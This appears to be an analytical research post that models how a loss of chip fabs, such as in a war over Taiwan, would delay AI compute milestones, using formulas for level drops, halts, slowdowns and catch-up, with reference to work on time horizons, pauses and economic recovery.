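Past growth in the number of AI chips also came from giving them a larger share of existing wafer capacity, which can't continue indefinitely. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's N5 and N3 production lines, according to Dean. Dean expected them to need no more than about 40% by 2027, even if their production doubled every year while the lines expanded by only around 15% a year. Most of the growth would then come from wafers that might otherwise have become phone or laptop chips. The surviving fabs could also shift some wafers to AI chips, but going from 40% to 100% would multiply output by 2.5 only once, and further growth would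 require new fabs.

Chipmakers were slow to build new fabs even before any war. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, reports that chipmakers are reluctant to expand production aggressively, and that AI companies' leaders consistently name chip manufacturing as the main limit on new compute. An executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, also described TSMC's capacity as a limit. Higher prices after a war might overcome some of the reluctance. They would help less with the work that the surviving fabs currently leave to TSMC, such as advanced packaging. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%.

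The level drop's weak point is its assumption that growth is unchanged, which matters more than the exact size of the loss. Suppose that 60% of output disappears and the surviving output then grows 1.8 times a year instead of 2.2. The delay rises from 10½ months to 15 at the near milestone, and from 1.15 years to about three at the far one. This far-milestone delay is slightly longer than the delay from losing 90% of output with growth unchanged.

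## What delay follows from a halt in chip production?

If all chip production stops for three years and then resumes where it left off, every later milestone arrives three years late. If only 60% of output is lost for three years and the surviving fabs don't expand, the near milestone still arrives about 2.5 years late and the far one almost three. If fast growth was going to end on a fixed date anyway, a three-year halt can delay the far milestone by more than ten years.

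### A complete halt

Suppose that all output stops for T years while the installed chips keep running. Production then restarts at the level and growth rate it had on the day of the shock. The stock stays at its starting size for T years and then repeats its old path:

stock after t years = starting stock × g^(t − T)

Setting this equal to the milestone and solving for t gives the old arrival date plus T, which is the lost-years representation. In the running example, a three-year halt moves the near milestone from 1.4 to 4.4 years after the shock, and the far one from 5.8 to 8.8. The delay doesn't depend on the growth rate, so a forecaster needs to know only the length of the halt to calculate it.

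The delay equals T only if production restarts at its output on the shock date. Restarting at the higher output once planned for three years later would be a form of catch-up. The replacement times estimated earlier use the same definition, so they can serve as T. For destroyed fabs and lost engineers, that means four to eight lost years.

If 30% of the chip stock retires each year, as in GATE, retirement adds only about eight weeks to the delay at the near milestone and less than a day at the far one. About 34 of every 100 chips are left after three years without production. But before the halt, the fabs were making enough chips to replace old ones and also expand the stock, so they soon fill the gap once they restart.

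### A partial halt

Now suppose that a shock removes 60% of output for three years, the other 40% stays flat, and full output then resumes at its old level and growth rate. When the shock hits, the stock is 100 units and the fabs are making about 79 units a year. The plan for the first year is higher, at 120 units, because the rate was due to rise during the year. The remaining 40% of output is about 32 units a year, or 95 over three years, so the stock is 195 when full output resumes.

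From then on, the stock is the old path, three years late, plus those 95 units. To reach 300, the late path has to get to only 205 instead of 300, which takes 0.9 years. The near milestone therefore arrives 3.9 years after the shock instead of 1.4, a delay of 2.5 years. At the far milestone the late path has to reach 9,905 instead of 10,000, which saves only four days. For any milestone that falls after the halt:

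delay = T − log(M / (M − r × T × ln(g))) / log(g)

Here r is the share of output that survives, M is the milestone as a multiple of the starting stock, and ln is the natural logarithm. The size of the loss turns out to matter surprisingly little for the far milestone:

| Output missing for three years, with the rest flat | Stock after three years | Delay at 3 times | Delay at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
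| 100% | 100 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 90% | 124 | 2.9 years | 3.0 years |
| 60% | 195 | 2.5 years | 2.99 years |
| None, but output stops growing | 337 | 1.1 years | 2.97 years |

In the last row, the world loses no fabs, but output stays flat for three years and the far milestone arrives almost three years late.

This explains why a temporary loss of 60% of output delays the far milestone by almost three years, while a permanent loss of the same size delayed it by only 1.15 years in the level-drop calculation. In that calculation, the surviving fabs kept growing their output 2.2-fold a year. At that pace they would match the whole industry's old output after 14 months, long before anyone had rebuilt the missing fabs. Most of the delay in the lost-years representation comes from the lack of expansion, and only a little from the missing chips.

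A forecaster who uses lost years therefore needs a reason to think that the surviving chipmakers can't expand. One fairly good reason is that even TSMC needs two to three years to build a fab. But companies had already started building some fabs outside Taiwan, and those could still open during the halt. So three completely flat years are probably too pessimistic for a war that spares the other chipmaking countries.

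The delay depends much less on whether the lost output returns gradually or all at once. Even if production ran at its full pre-war level throughout an eight-year halt, the extra chips would bring the far milestone forward by only a month.

### Converting a drop into lost years

A level drop and a number of lost years can describe the same path. The level-drop formula, log(1 / (1 − s)) / log(g), converts a drop into lost years, so a 60% drop at 2.2-fold annual growth equals 1.16 lost years. Conversely, T lost years equal a drop of 1 − g^(−T). At the same growth rate, three lost years equal a 91% drop, which is far worse than a 60% drop. If compute grew by only 1.25 times a year, three lost years would equal a 49% drop.

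A drop in the level of compute and a delay are interchangeable only while the growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic chart, constant growth is a straight line, and moving that line down gives the same line as moving it right. If the growth rate changes, the line bends and the two moves give different results.

### What if growth was going to slow anyway?

Suppose the stock grows by a factor of 2.2 a year for five years and 1.25 a year after that. Without a shock, it reaches 51.5 times its starting size after five years and 100 times after eight.

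If a shock halts all chip production for three years, production restarts three years after the shock. When growth slows depends on why it would have slowed without the shock.

If the slowdown comes on its original date, only two years of 2.2-fold growth remain after the restart. The stock grows 4.84-fold in those years and must then grow another 20.7-fold at 1.25-fold a year, which takes 13.6 years. The milestone arrives 18.6 years after the shock, a delay of 10.6 years. That is how long 1.25-fold growth takes to replace the three lost years of 2.2-fold growth, so the halt has the same effect here as a 91% level drop with slow regrowth.

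If growth instead slows when the stock reaches 51.5 times its starting size, the halt postpones the slowdown too. The stock still grows at the faster rate for five years, so the delay stays at three years.

| When growth falls to 1.25 times a year | Far milestone without a halt | With a three-year halt | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.8 years | 8.8 years | 3.0 years |
| When the stock reaches 51.5 times its starting size | 8.0 years | 11.0 years | 3.0 years |
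| Five years after the date of the shock | 8.0 years | 18.6 years | 10.6 years |

The near milestone arrives three years late in every row, because the stock reaches it before growth slows.

The delay from a 60% level drop also depends on what triggers the slowdown in growth. The far milestone comes 1.16 years later if growth slows at a set level of compute, but 4.1 years later if it slows on a set date. A forecaster who converts the drop to 1.16 lost years and shifts the whole path to the right therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the slowdown will also come 1.16 years later.

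Each year of fast growth permanently lost to the halt takes 3.5 years of slow growth to make up. In an intermediate case, where the slowdown starts later by half the length of the halt, the world loses 1.5 years of fast growth and reaches the far milestone 6.8 years late.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds a similar pattern without any shock to chip production. It uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress they require happens before compute growth slows. A halt before 2028 would remove some of the years of fast growth, unless OpenAI's spending plans shifted later too.

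### What decides when fast growth ends?

If the cause of the slowdown would keep advancing while the fabs stood idle, the slowdown starts on the same date as it would have without the halt. If the cause instead depends on how much compute people have already bought, the slowdown starts at the same level of compute, and so at a later date.

A slowdown caused by lack of money would depend mostly on the level of compute reached, rather than the date. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that, on current trends, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion by 2030. It describes the first as borderline plausible and the second as unlikely unless AI becomes much more capable by then. When funding stops rising, compute growth falls from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year, the rate at which price-performance improves. If no one could buy the chips for three years, developers would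 face these costs three years later.

*The case for AGI by 2030* similarly predicts that AI will either reach roughly human-level generality by about 2030 or slow down, because investment and the research workforce can't keep growing exponentially. The 2030 date also depends on both growing at current rates until then.

Epoch AI's argument about lead times depends even more directly on the level. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while expansion that requires a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster is delayed from about 2030 to about 2035. A halt would delay the whole sequence without adding any steps.

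However, rebuilding could use up the easy sources of growth, such as old production lines that companies could convert to AI chips. Growth would then slow at a lower level of compute than it would have without the halt. If that level fell by 60%, from 51.5 to 20.6 times the starting stock, a three-year halt would delay the far milestone by almost six years.

Europe 2031 is harder to classify. It gives growth rates for particular years, so a forecaster who only inserts a halt will keep the slowdown on its original date. But it attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of EUV machines, and projects that around 700 of them will exist by 2031. If ASML kept delivering machines during the halt, chipmakers would have more machines relative to the smaller stock of chips, and growth in 2031 could be faster than 1.25-fold, unless the war had destroyed TSMC's machines and so removed the surplus.

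Investors' behaviour is the strongest reason to tie the slowdown to the calendar, or to assume something worse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment in AI depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the market. On this view, a pause would probably end the boom and leave only the slow improvement of hardware. If growth resumed at 1.25 times a year right after a three-year halt, the far milestone would arrive 15.7 years late.

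That argument is about a deliberate pause in AI development, and a chip shortage would affect investors differently. Customers would still want AI, existing data centres would become more valuable, and governments might pay for new fabs. But a war over Taiwan could cause a recession, and companies that had borrowed to build data centres would owe interest on buildings they couldn't fill with chips.

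Tying the slowdown to a level of compute seems the better default, because most of the published reasons for a slowdown concern the cost or scale of compute. A forecaster who expects a financial crash should move the slowdown closer to its original date, or start it when chip production restarts.

### Why is a halt in chips not a halt in progress?

The delays discussed so far are in physical compute. AI companies can also make progress with better algorithms and better use of the chips they have, so a halt in chip production can delay AI capabilities by much less time than the halt lasts.

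A recent example is a much smaller halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for limits on the speed of AI development and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

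Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect, but the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues, including experiments, algorithmic improvements and post-training (the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful one). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) even consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

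A different kind of pause has a much larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it stayed in place throughout.

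Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait for every new model delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. During each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The total delay is still more than twice as long as a single wait, probably because the repeated waits keep slowing the process by which AI improves AI. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they come from the same family of models, so they don't independently confirm each other.

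A lasting cut in research compute resembles a loss of chips more than either pause does, and it causes a longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting AI companies to 15% of their compute for capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability once AI automates its own development. Their example company starts at 64%, so its research compute would fall by 77%. At the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Dean projected for the leading company's compute, the level-drop formula gives a delay of 1.2 years. The close match is partly luck, because their model includes software, which the formula leaves out.

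The two-to-three-day result should not be scaled up to a war over Taiwan. During the six-week pretraining delay, Anthropic keeps all its chips and can use them for other research. In a three-year production halt, the chips planned for those years never get made, which leaves less compute than planned for every use. Multiplying the result by 26, the ratio of three years to six weeks, would therefore give too short a delay, only about two months.

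## What delay follows if compute grows more slowly afterwards?

If growth slows for a fixed number of years, the delay stops increasing once the slow period ends. A permanent slowdown delays more distant milestones by longer. In the running example, permanently halving the growth rate delays the near milestone by 1.4 years and the far one by 5.8 years. A milestone at 10,000 times the starting compute would come 11.7 years late.

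### The two formulas

Halving the growth rate here means halving the logarithm of the annual growth factor, so that every doubling takes twice as long. Growth of 2.2 times a year then becomes 1.48 times a year, the square root of 2.2. Halving the percentage instead, from 120% a year to 60%, gives growth of 1.6 times a year and delays the far milestone by only 4.0 years, so it helps to state which definition a forecast uses.

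Suppose growth falls from a factor of g to a factor of h for n years and then returns to g. By the end of the slow period the stock has grown by h^n. The old path would have needed only n × log(h) / log(g) years to grow that much, and the rest of the n years is the delay:

delay = n × (1 − log(h) / log(g))

Three years at half the log growth rate therefore cause a delay of 1.5 years. After those three years, the stock is 69% below its old path, so a forecaster could describe the loss as either a 69% level drop or 1.5 lost years. If growth stops completely, h is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the delay is the full n years.

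That formula works for any milestone reached after the slow period. If growth never recovers, the wait for a milestone M is log(M) / log(h) instead of log(M) / log(g), which gives:

delay = original wait × (log(g) / log(h) − 1)

| Growth after the shock | Delay at 3 times | Delay at 100 times | Delay at 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 times a year for 3 years, then 2.2 | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
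| 1.48 times a year for 10 years, then 2.2 | 1.4 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.8 times a year for good | 0.5 years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1.48 times a year for good | 1.4 years | 5.8 years | 11.7 years |
| 1.25 times a year for good | 3.5 years | 14.8 years | 29.6 years |

A three-year slowdown and a permanent one delay the near milestone by the same amount, because the compute stock reaches it while growth is still slow. The delay to distant milestones depends heavily on how long the slowdown lasts.

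Small errors in the growth factor also matter more when growth is slow. Lowering it from 2.2 to 2.1 adds about four months to the wait for the far milestone, while lowering it from 1.25 to 1.2 adds 4.6 years.

These formulas slow the growth of the stock, whereas fabs determine output. If every fab survives but output grows by a factor of only 1.48 a year after the shock, the stock still grows quickly for a while because output is already high. The delay is then about four months at the near milestone and 4.1 years at the far one, less than the 1.4 and 5.8 years in the table. If the shock also permanently removes 60% of output, the delays rise to 1.8 and 6.4 years. Most of the 6.4 years comes from slower growth, since the same loss with growth unchanged causes a delay of only 1.15 years.

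### Does AI progress slow down along with compute?

The milestones so far have been amounts of compute. A forecaster needs to know how AI's ability depends on compute to estimate how much more slowly AI itself would improve. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker give the most direct answer in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They conclude that if compute growth halves, growth in the length of the software tasks that AI can complete also halves.

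Their measure of ability is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an AI agent has a given chance, usually 50% or 80%, of completing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, so an AI with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes.

To estimate OpenAI's compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reconstructed its research spending from 2018 to 2025 using the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They then converted dollars into operations, which required some guesses about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid. OpenAI's compute and the time horizons of its models both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate.

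Two lines that rise together don't prove that one causes the other, so the paper also has a theoretical model. In the model, the time horizon depends on the effective compute used in training, and software improves at a pace set by the compute available for experiments. The constant growth of both compute and time horizons then implies that a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Mathematicians call this a power law. If it continues to hold, the two growth rates are proportional:

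future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the horizon has been doubling every seven months, halving compute growth lengthens the doubling time to 14 months. The result isn't very sensitive to the number of researchers. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

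Whitfill and his co-authors tested the power law on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If the power law is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope.

One common slope roughly fits the 30 data points. It accounts for about 91% of the variation that remains after each combination of model family and benchmark gets its own starting level (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The lines flatten somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its largest Llama on the same text as the smaller ones, which is an inefficient use of compute. Adjusting for this raises the R² to 0.949.

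This is decent evidence for a power law, but it comes from only two model families. Most of the time horizons are also estimates from scores on other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether software progress would slow along with compute.

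### Why do harder milestones slip further?

The forecast combines OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, with price-performance that keeps improving at its past rate. One-week tasks at 50% reliability come about two years late, one-month tasks at 50% reliability four years late, and one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years late.

This is the permanent-slowdown formula with a delayed start, because only progress after 2028 slows. A month is about four times as long as a week, so going from one-week to one-month tasks takes two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. In the forecast, it takes about two years longer. An AI system becomes 50% reliable at a given task length before it becomes 80% reliable, so more of the progress needed for 80% reliability falls in the slow period.

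The delays would be even longer if returns to compute diminish. The paper tests this with a power law that weakens as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better than a fixed one. The ability to do one-week tasks then arrives seven years late instead of two, because it requires more compute and more of that compute has to come from the years of slower growth.

A fab loss in the next year or two would make the slowdown in compute growth start earlier, which would delay milestones that would otherwise have been reached before it. An easy way to represent this in the model is to move OpenAI's slowdown from 2028 to the date of the war.

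### Has the time-horizon trend held?

The forecast started from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newer data from a larger set of tasks support the acceleration. METR (2026) still found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

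*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured 50% horizon rose from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warns that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

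Some of the acceleration might come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025.

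But growth stayed fast after that. In METR's newer estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. That implies a doubling time of just under four months, though from only two uncertain points. Errors in the human completion times don't seem to explain the trend either. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and other uncertainty in those times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*).

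The acceleration in progress is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality, because Epoch AI's estimates show no matching acceleration in compute. Either each increase in compute now produces more progress than before, or something else is contributing, such as better training methods. Slower compute growth could still mean slower progress, but the ratio in the formula would have to change.

The forecast's date of 2033 for one-month tasks also looks too late. In March 2026, Cotra expected time horizons of over 100 hours by the end of the year, and a working month is about 170 hours. AI could therefore complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, in which case the slowdown wouldn't delay this milestone.

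AI is probably further behind on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take almost three years at one doubling every seven months. If compute growth halved and horizons slowed in proportion, those doublings would take almost six years. A lasting slowdown would therefore delay milestones defined by real work more than those defined by benchmarks.

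### Lead times could slow growth without a war

Compute growth may slow even if every fab survives. Investors who want to see returns before each tenfold expansion will have to wait longer as the projects get bigger, and Epoch AI estimates how much longer:

| What the company has to do | Compute investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
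| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab substantially | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

If each tenfold step adds a year to the lead time, the first step in the running example would take a year longer than its usual 2.9 years, the second two years longer, and so on. The far milestone, two steps away, would come three years late, and a milestone at 10,000 times, four steps away, would come ten years late (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). The delay therefore grows faster than the number of steps, whereas in the permanent-slowdown formula it grows in proportion to them.

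That simple version gives a shorter delay than Epoch AI's own. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. With a year added at each step, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars in about 2033, while Epoch AI's estimate is around 2035.

The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Epoch AI considers it plausible that each tenfold step adds only four months, which would cut the three-year delay to one year. Companies can also shorten lead times by spending more or applying for permits early. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Investors might not wait for a finished product if they could use benchmarks to judge sooner whether it will be profitable.

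### Would a fab loss add to that slowdown or replace it?

The slowdown after a loss of chip factories would partly add to the slowdown already projected, but would mostly replace it. The added delay comes from needing new fabs sooner. Epoch AI expects companies to need them at around $300 billion of investment, when existing fabs can no longer supply enough chips. If a shock removed 60% of capacity and the threshold fell in proportion, companies would need new fabs at $120 billion. On a logarithmic scale, that drop is 40% of a tenfold step, so projects of a given size would take about five months longer. A 90% loss would lower the threshold tenfold, to $30 billion, and add a year.

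The rest of the two delays would overlap. After a war, companies would wait for new fabs straight away, and they could build power plants and data centres during the same years. The long wait that Epoch AI expects at the $300 billion stage would happen earlier, so there is little reason to count it again later.

It is easiest to double count a shortage of chipmaking capacity when the baseline already includes one. In Europe 2031, compute growth falls to 1.25 times a year, mainly because there are too few lithography machines. Halving the log growth rate to account for lost fabs as well would lower growth to 1.12 times a year and lengthen the wait for a hundredfold increase from 20.6 years to 41. It is better to project the limits from lithography machines and lost fabs separately and use the lower one for each year.

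That works only when both limits concern the same thing. If the war also made investors more cautious, they might insist on smaller steps or longer trials even after the fabs reopened. This would slow growth separately, on top of the effect of the fab shortage.

### When is slower growth the right description?

Slower growth is a suitable way to represent a shock that damages the world's ability to add new chip capacity. Losing existing capacity doesn't by itself lower the later growth rate.

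Stalled investment is the clearest case of slower growth. If a financial crash held spending flat, chip output would grow only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of 1.49 a year. That is almost exactly the halved growth rate in the running example.

Losing toolmakers would have a similar effect, since no surviving fab could expand without new machines, but a war confined to Taiwan would probably spare most of them. Losing TSMC's engineers is more likely. Other companies could keep their own fabs running without those engineers, but would open new ones more slowly and with worse yields. Compute would also grow more slowly if chips improved more slowly.

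Even these causes might not last, since new engineers can learn and investors usually come back. If the log growth rate of compute were halved for the four to eight years it might take to replace destroyed fabs and lost engineers, the far milestone would come two to four years late. If the slowdown never ended, the delay would be 5.8 years.

Projecting permanently slower growth overstates the harm most when the world has lost only fabs and can still build more. After a 60% loss of output, the compute stock grows only 1.48-fold in the first year, even if the surviving fabs keep expanding at the usual pace. A forecaster who treated that slowdown as a permanent halving of the log growth rate would expect the far milestone to arrive 5.8 years late instead of 1.15 years late.

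## Could compute return to its old path?

Compute could return to its old path if chip production grew faster than usual for a while after the shock. In the running example, if a 60% gap, measured in logarithms, halves every year, the near milestone arrives about four months late and the far one a week late. Permanently slower growth, by contrast, delays distant milestones the most. The economic evidence for catch-up is mixed. Countries tend to replace buildings and machines after a disaster, but lost expertise is much harder to replace, and economies often stay below their old trend after a financial crisis.

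### The catch-up formula

If a shock leaves the compute stock at 40% of its old path, as in the level drop, the stock is log(2.5) below the path on a logarithmic scale. In a catch-up, this gap shrinks by the same fraction every year. If the gap halves every year, the stock is at 63% of its old path after one year, 80% after two and 89% after three.

The delay shrinks in proportion to the gap:

delay = level-drop delay × (1/2)^(t / H)

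Here H is the number of years the gap takes to halve, and t is the date when the stock reaches the milestone. That date is the original date plus the delay, so the delay appears on both sides of the equation and the forecaster has to solve for it by repeated substitution. For the near milestone, starting from the original date of 1.39 years gives a delay of 0.44 years. Substituting the new date of 1.84 years gives 0.33 years, and after a few more rounds the delay settles at 0.35 years, or about four months.

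| Time for the gap to halve | Growth in the first year | Delay at 3 times | Delay at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.4 times | 7 weeks | 3 hours |
| 1 year | 3.5 times | 4 months | 1 week |
| 2 years | 2.9 times | 7 months | 7½ weeks |
| 4 years | 2.5 times | 9½ months | 4½ months |
| Never (the level drop) | 2.2 times | 14 months | 14 months |

To halve the gap in a year, a stock of 40 units would have to grow by 99 units. The original plan would have added 120 that year, and a level drop would add only 48. Growth of 99 might be possible if the fabs had only lost power, but not if they still had to be built.

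A slow start to the catch-up delays distant milestones only slightly. Suppose the gap stays at 60% for three years while companies build new fabs, and then halves every year. The near milestone arrives 14 months late, as in the level drop, but the far one is less than eight weeks late.

The formula applies to a shock that removes chips and fabs in the same proportion. If the installed chips survive and the gap in output halves every year, the near milestone is delayed by just under five months and the far one by about 24 days. The far milestone is later than in the table because the chips not made during the recovery are still missing. Output would have to rise above its old path for a time to replace them.

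*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses the same mathematical form. It treats untapped investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as pools, and AI developers use up a fixed percentage of what remains in each pool every year. Forecasters can't use its rates to estimate how fast chip production would recover, because the rates were chosen partly to make rapid AI progress begin around 2040.

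### What would speed up the recovery?

Money is the most obvious reason to expect a catch-up. After a war, the biggest cloud companies would have fast-growing budgets but too few chips to buy. They could use some of the unspent money to prepay for chips, which would help chipmakers finance new fabs. Governments would probably add emergency funds. Once the industry had learned to build many fabs at once, it might keep up that pace after replacing the lost ones, and output would then grow faster than before the war.

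Chip designers could also keep working while the fabs stood idle. At Dean's rate of 1.35 times a year, three years of design work would make each new chip about 2.5 times as powerful. If production stopped completely for three years and then resumed at the old volume with these better designs, the far milestone would arrive 1.9 years late instead of three. This is optimistic because some of the improvement in chips comes from better manufacturing processes, and designers learn a lot from seeing their chips made and used.

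If companies kept building data centres and power plants during a long chip shortage, new chips could go straight into buildings that already had electricity once the shortage ended.

Money, chip designs and empty data centres cannot replace a fab. They speed up the recovery once chips are available again, but until then they can do little to raise output.

### Does the overhang argument apply?

People who discuss pausing AI often worry about an "overhang", meaning progress that becomes possible during a pause and then happens very quickly afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay about deliberate limits on training, compares two simple models of a leading AI company that stops doing larger training runs and later resumes. In one, a very fast catch-up, the company jumps back to the curve it would have followed without the pause. In the other, which matches the lost-years representation,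 progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves the company two years behind that curve.

The essay puts the answer somewhere in between, without saying where. A pause makes a full return to the old curve less likely, partly because companies learn by repetition. A training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A company that pauses also misses some of the benefits of continued progress, such as AI tools that speed up research, revenue from products, and the investors and talented staff that visible progress attracts.

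These reasons also apply to a chip shortage. A company with too few chips would do fewer large training runs, earn less from its products and have less to reinvest.

The sudden jump that can follow a limit on training mostly wouldn't follow a loss of fabs. Fabs keep making chips during a training limit, so the hardware is available when the limit ends, but after a loss of fabs those chips are never made. The AI Impacts essay makes a similar distinction, saying that overhang clearly doesn't apply when the cost of compute rises.

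*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a post by felipecalerof, describes AI as the top of a stack of technologies. If a government restricts training, the chips and algorithms underneath keep improving, and capabilities partly "snap back" when the restriction ends. Chip factories are near the bottom of that stack, so losing them leaves fewer things improving underneath. Toolmakers and chip designers could continue their work, but there would be no stockpile of new AI chips ready to use.

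A forecaster who expects a partial recovery can make part of the gap permanent. If half of the logarithmic gap closes at the one-year rate and the other half never closes, compute settles at 63% of its old path. The delay is about 8½ months at the near milestone and seven months at the far one.

### What could make the loss permanent?

Engineers raise a fab's yield by running wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting the machines, so three years without production also means three years without that learning. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, reviews economic growth models with the same problem, in which a temporary recession permanently lowers output because workers miss out on learning and companies do less research. In others, a recession has the opposite effect because idle workers move into research or weak companies close.

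Investors might leave as well, and whether they return depends partly on what they expect others to do. Yamagishi (2023) studied this in Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb destroyed the city centre. The centre regained its population density within five years, although it had no great natural advantages. In a model fitted to the city's data, the recovery depended on people wanting to be near other people and businesses, and expecting the centre to recover.

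Something similar could happen with chips. A toolmaker will expand if it expects chipmakers to order more machines, and chipmakers will order them if they expect AI companies to keep buying. A shared expectation that the boom will return therefore helps bring it back, but compute could stay on a lower path if everyone expects the boom to be over, even though companies could afford to rebuild.

### Do economies recover from large losses?

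AI Impacts doubts that there is a great historical analogue for an AI pause, in which an outside cause stops a steadily growing input and later lets it grow again. But economists have studied the related question of whether output returns to its old path after a disaster or crisis.

Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, describe four possible paths an economy could take after a disaster. In "creative destruction", rebuilding and innovation speed up growth and lift the economy above its old trend. In "build back better", output falls at first, but new equipment eventually raises it above the trend. "Recovery to trend" is the same as catch-up. In "no recovery", growth resumes but output stays below the trend, as in a level drop.

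To find out which is right, they used weather data to reconstruct every country's exposure to tropical cyclones from 1950 to 2008, then compared each country's growth before and after a storm. Whether a cyclone hits in a particular year is close to random, so this is a better test than comparing countries that had crises with countries that didn't.

The results fit "no recovery". A cyclone year in the worst 10% lowered income per person by 7.4% twenty years later, or about 3.7 years of average growth. The loss built up through slightly slower growth over some 15 years, and neither rich nor poor countries rebounded. For compute, the equivalent would be a long but temporary slowdown in growth that leaves compute permanently below its old path.

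The shape of the path is more useful here than the number of years. An economy growing at a normal rate takes 3.7 years to make up a 7.4% loss, but compute growing 2.2-fold a year would make it up in about five weeks. A chip industry that more than doubles its output every year might also repair damage sooner than a whole country.

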